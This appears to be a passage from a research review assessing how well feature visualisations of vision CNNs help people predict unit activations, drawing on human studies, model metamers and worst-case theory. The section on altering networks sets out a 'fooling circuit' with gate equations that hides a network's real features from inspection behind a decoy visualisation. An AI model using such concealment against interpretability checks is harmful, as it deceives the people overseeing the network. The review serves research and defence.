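If the images explain a unit, they should help people predict its response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In the main version of the task, participants saw nine synthetic images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They also did the task with ImageNet photographs as the reference images. People who saw no reference images scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

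| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | one strong | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues because they had included photographs only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. Channels chosen because their images seemed easy to interpret gave slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

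The task does not fully test the claim about causes. Suppose a unit responds to lawn mowers, and all the reference photographs show mowers on grass. Someone who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to grass will still usually pick the right photograph, because the test photographs also show mowers on grass. Borowski and colleagues replied to a similar objection that explanations are mainly meant to cover a network's behaviour on natural images. That is reasonable, but a person could predict that behaviour well without knowing its cause.

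They also chose test photographs from the extremes of a channel's activations to make the task as easy as possible, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. The scores apply only to the 2017 method, and Borowski and colleagues left open whether other kinds of synthetic image would do better.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understood what caused a GoogLeNet channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the channel and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the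 higher activation. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

The experiment involved 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers. Each online participant saw only one type of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| synthetic | 67% |
| photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |

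All the reference images improved the score significantly, but only by about seven percentage points. Synthetic images had no significant advantage over photographs, even though they were supposed to be better for this kind of task. The two researchers who had designed the experiment scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants, so a lack of effort or understanding can't explain the low scores.

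People scored above 50% without reference images because they could guess that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy that left this object most visible would have been right 63% of the time. Knowing the unit added little beyond knowing how photographs are usually composed. The square may also have been too large or the wrong shape to isolate the important feature, which would make even a good explanation less useful. Results varied widely between units. People could easily recognise what one unit responded to, apparently yellow and black, but they scored close to chance on many others.

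### More networks and harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task again, with two different photographs, in a larger study called *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested nine networks, the oldest of which was GoogLeNet, and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. About 76,000 of these passed all their quality checks.

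With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all the networks. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network where the researchers compared the two. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from the ordinary version, though still less helpful than photographs. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust networks produce clearer images.

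The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50. Instead of the photographs with the most extreme activations, they used ones at the 99th percentile, which activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs but less strongly than about 12,000 in a set of 1.2 million. With synthetic references, scores fell almost to chance. The synthetic images therefore gave people little idea of which photographs activate the unit strongly but not exceptionally.

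A synthetic image may still accurately show what activates a unit most strongly. But a unit may combine several features, and an image that contains all of them at full strength may not help people recognise a photograph that contains only some. People's scores also fell sharply when the references were photographs, so part of the difficulty comes from explaining a unit by its extreme activations.

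### Altering a network to mislead its visualisations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Their "fooling circuit" exploits the difference between photographs and the images that appear during a search. It has six units:

- F is the original unit.
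- D is a decoy, which responds to whatever pattern the attacker wants people to see.
- E is a classifier that distinguishes photographs from images made during a search.
- B and C are gates that let through either D or F.
- A is the unit that people will visualise.

If E is 0 for a photograph and 1 for a search image, and the activations of D and F are not negative, one can write the circuit as

B = ReLU(D − k(1 − E))

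C = ReLU(F − kE)

A = B + C,

where k is a large constant. Suppose k is 1,000, F is 8 and D is 30. For a photograph, B is ReLU(30 − 1,000) = 0 and C is 8, so A is 8, exactly like the original unit. During a search, C is 0 and B is 30, so the gradient comes only from the decoy.

Using this circuit, they made a GoogLeNet unit's visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*. In another experiment, they altered the whole last layer so that each class unit had the visualisation of a different class. Their classifier E was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

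Geirhos and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 without using a classifier. Searches usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does, so the researchers added a term that stays at zero until a filter's response exceeds its highest value for photographs. Above that value, the term steers the search towards a chosen image. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

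Xiao and Kreiman had found a similar gap in CaffeNet, which would allow for such a hidden term, but Geirhos and colleagues did not test AlexNet or CaffeNet.

Other researchers have since manipulated visualisations by retraining a network's existing weights, without adding a circuit. A basic defence is to look at the photographs that activate the unit most. In the fooling circuit, A responds to photographs as F does, so its top photographs would still be ones that strongly activate F, and would not resemble the *Mona Lisa*. Researchers can also vary the starting image and the search method, or keep the search within the range of activations that photographs produce. These checks make deception harder but can't rule it out, because an attacker who knows about them can try to design around them.

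### Unaltered networks and silent units

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether an unaltered GoogLeNet processes synthetic images in the same way as photographs, because deliberate deception is not a concern for CaffeNet, whose origin is well known. At each layer, they compared the activations for a class's synthetic image with those for photographs of the class. They used a scale on which 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

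The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Before that rise, a synthetic crocodile was about as similar to photographs of crocodiles as photographs of flowers or pizzas were. A synthetic image can therefore produce the right class score even though its activations in the earlier layers are quite different from those of photographs of that class. This is less worrying in the early layers, which respond to details such as edges and colours, than in the middle layers, where one would hope to find responses to parts of a crocodile.

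They also found units that never activated for any photograph in the ImageNet training set. These "silent units" made up between 2% and 4% of the units in three ResNets, but GoogLeNet had only 11. In ResNet-50, visualisations of silent channels looked just like those of active ones. A clear visualisation is therefore not evidence that the network uses the unit to classify photographs. Whether it does also depends on which later units receive its output, which activation maximisation doesn't examine. AlexNet's fc8 neurons are less affected because their outputs are the class scores.

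### The limits of knowing a maximum

Even a perfect search finds only the images at which a unit's activation is highest or lowest. Suppose an image is a single brightness value from 0 to 1, and two units both have an activation of 0 at brightness 0 and 1 at brightness 1. The first unit's activation stays close to 0 until a brightness of 0.9, then rises steeply. The second unit's activation has almost reached 1 by a brightness of 0.1. The two units have identical visualisations, but at a brightness of 0.5 the first unit's activation is close to 0 and the second's is close to 1. Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess 0.5, which is wrong by almost 0.5 for both units.

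Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Guessing halfway between a unit's lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller maximum error. Nor can any method guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. Such guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input.

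The theorem concerns the worst case, and real units are evidently more predictable than that, since Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 72% to 82% of the time. The theorem still explains why a convincing picture can't replace a test on other images. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that they did not consider feature visualisation a "dead end", and proposed designing networks that make it more reliable. As very preliminary support, they found that people understood GoogLeNet units somewhat better when the direction of the gradient changed less in the first steps of a search.

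### Model metamers

The tests so far concern single units. The equivalent test for inversion is whether people can recognise an image that has the same code as a photograph. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same. Feather, Durango and colleagues applied this idea to networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). A model metamer is an image or sound that produces the same responses as a natural one at some layer of a network.

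To make a model metamer, the program starts from noise and changes it until its code at the chosen layer matches the photograph's. This is essentially Mahendran and Vedaldi's search without the penalties. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues kept an image only if its code was much closer to the photograph's than the codes of random pairs of photographs were to each other. The network also had to give both images the same label. The correlation between the two codes was typically close to 1.

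People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Metamers from early layers usually looked much like the photograph. People's recognition fell with depth and was near chance at the last layers of standard networks, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. In a test with 23 people, recognition declined in the same way for metamers from a slightly modified AlexNet, whether it was trained with or without labels.

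Further experiments, each with 20 or 21 people, varied AlexNet's training or the search:

| Change | Effect on recognition of AlexNet's metamers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | clearly better in the deep layers, but still incomplete |
| Training with random changes of the same size | no comparable benefit |
| Training on photographs repainted in various styles, to reduce reliance on texture | no improvement |
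| Ordinary training, with a smoothness penalty and a limit on pixel values in the search | better, but less so than with adversarial training |

The last row is the most relevant to AlexNet's inversions. Adding penalties much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's made the metamers easier to recognise, although the network was the same. Some of what people recognised in the 2014 reconstructions therefore depended on the prior. Even with the penalties, the metamers were far less recognisable than photographs.

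Regularised inversion thus hides much of a layer's invariance. Images with nearly the same fc7 code as a photograph of a dog may include other dogs, scrambled dogs and noise-like patterns. The penalties exclude most of the noise, so the reconstructions mainly show variations that people can interpret, such as an extra head or a different position. Fooling images had already shown that AlexNet can label noise with high confidence, but metamers are a stricter test because they match a whole code.

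This is consistent with Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that the deep layers preserve colour and rough position, because that finding concerned only natural photographs. A red apple and a green apple can have different codes even if each has the same code as some pattern of noise.

Most unrecognisable metamers also seem to depend on the peculiarities of one network. How well people recognised a network's metamers was closely correlated with how well other networks recognised them. If classification required the invariances behind these metamers, other good classifiers should share them.

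Resistance to adversarial changes is not enough to remove unrecognisable metamers either. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally resistant. One had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, and the other blurred signals before sampling them more coarsely, to prevent fine patterns from appearing as coarser ones. The blurring version had more recognisable metamers. This suggests that AlexNet's coarse sampling, which caused the spikes in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions, also contributes to its noise-like metamers.

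### Better priors for deeper networks

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, argued that the 2017 method performed poorly partly because its prior fails on deep networks. They found that images made for a vision transformer had far more fine ripples than photographs do, even though the method gives extra weight to gradual waves.

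Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave and changes only its position. One can write a wave along a row of pixels as

r · cos(2πfx + φ),

where f is its frequency, r its strength and φ its phase, which shifts the wave sideways. MACO sets r to the average for ImageNet photographs and searches only over φ. Fine ripples can therefore never become stronger than they are in an average photograph. This is still a weak prior, because the same waves with random phases produce only a cloudy texture. The arrangement that turns them into a shark has to come from the network.

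Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a task much like the 2021 one, in which people judged which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activated a unit more. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The units were output neurons for 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, not AlexNet.

People did significantly better with MACO images than with no images, and also better than with images from the 2017 method, which had no significant effect. Fel and colleagues reported the differences as log-odds. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without images, their estimates correspond to about 66% with the 2017 method, 75% with MACO when a mask hides the less important areas, and 79% with MACO without the mask.

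The result supports the view that a poor prior had held the method back. However, the study had no condition with natural photographs, so it doesn't show that MACO is better than looking at examples. Output neurons are also easier to explain than hidden ones, because the image often only has to make the class recognisable. People found the vision transformer the hardest of the three networks to predict.

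Images that looked more natural also activated the neurons less. When Fel and colleagues removed the mask, random crops and noise from MACO, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs. They acknowledged that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a misleading feature that the network relies on. A prior that makes the images easier to understand can therefore hide such a feature.

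### Using synthetic images alongside photographs

Many researchers recommend showing synthetic images together with natural examples. In the 2021 experiment, people did no better with a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images than with either type alone. But that task measured how well people could predict one particular change, and synthetic images can also suggest what to test. For example, Yosinski and colleagues' synthetic images showed that a conv5 neuron responded to flowers, which was not apparent from the photographs that activated it most.

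Photographs cannot always replace synthetic images. Someone may have a network but not its training data, or two features may appear together in every available photograph. In such cases, a synthetic image can suggest which feature causes the network's response, and researchers can test this by covering or changing that feature in a photograph.

Recent evidence that activation maximisation is useful comes from neuroscience, where nobody can record a neuron's response to a million photographs. In most of Wang and Ponce's 2026 experiments on monkeys, for example, images from the fc6 generator significantly increased neurons' firing.
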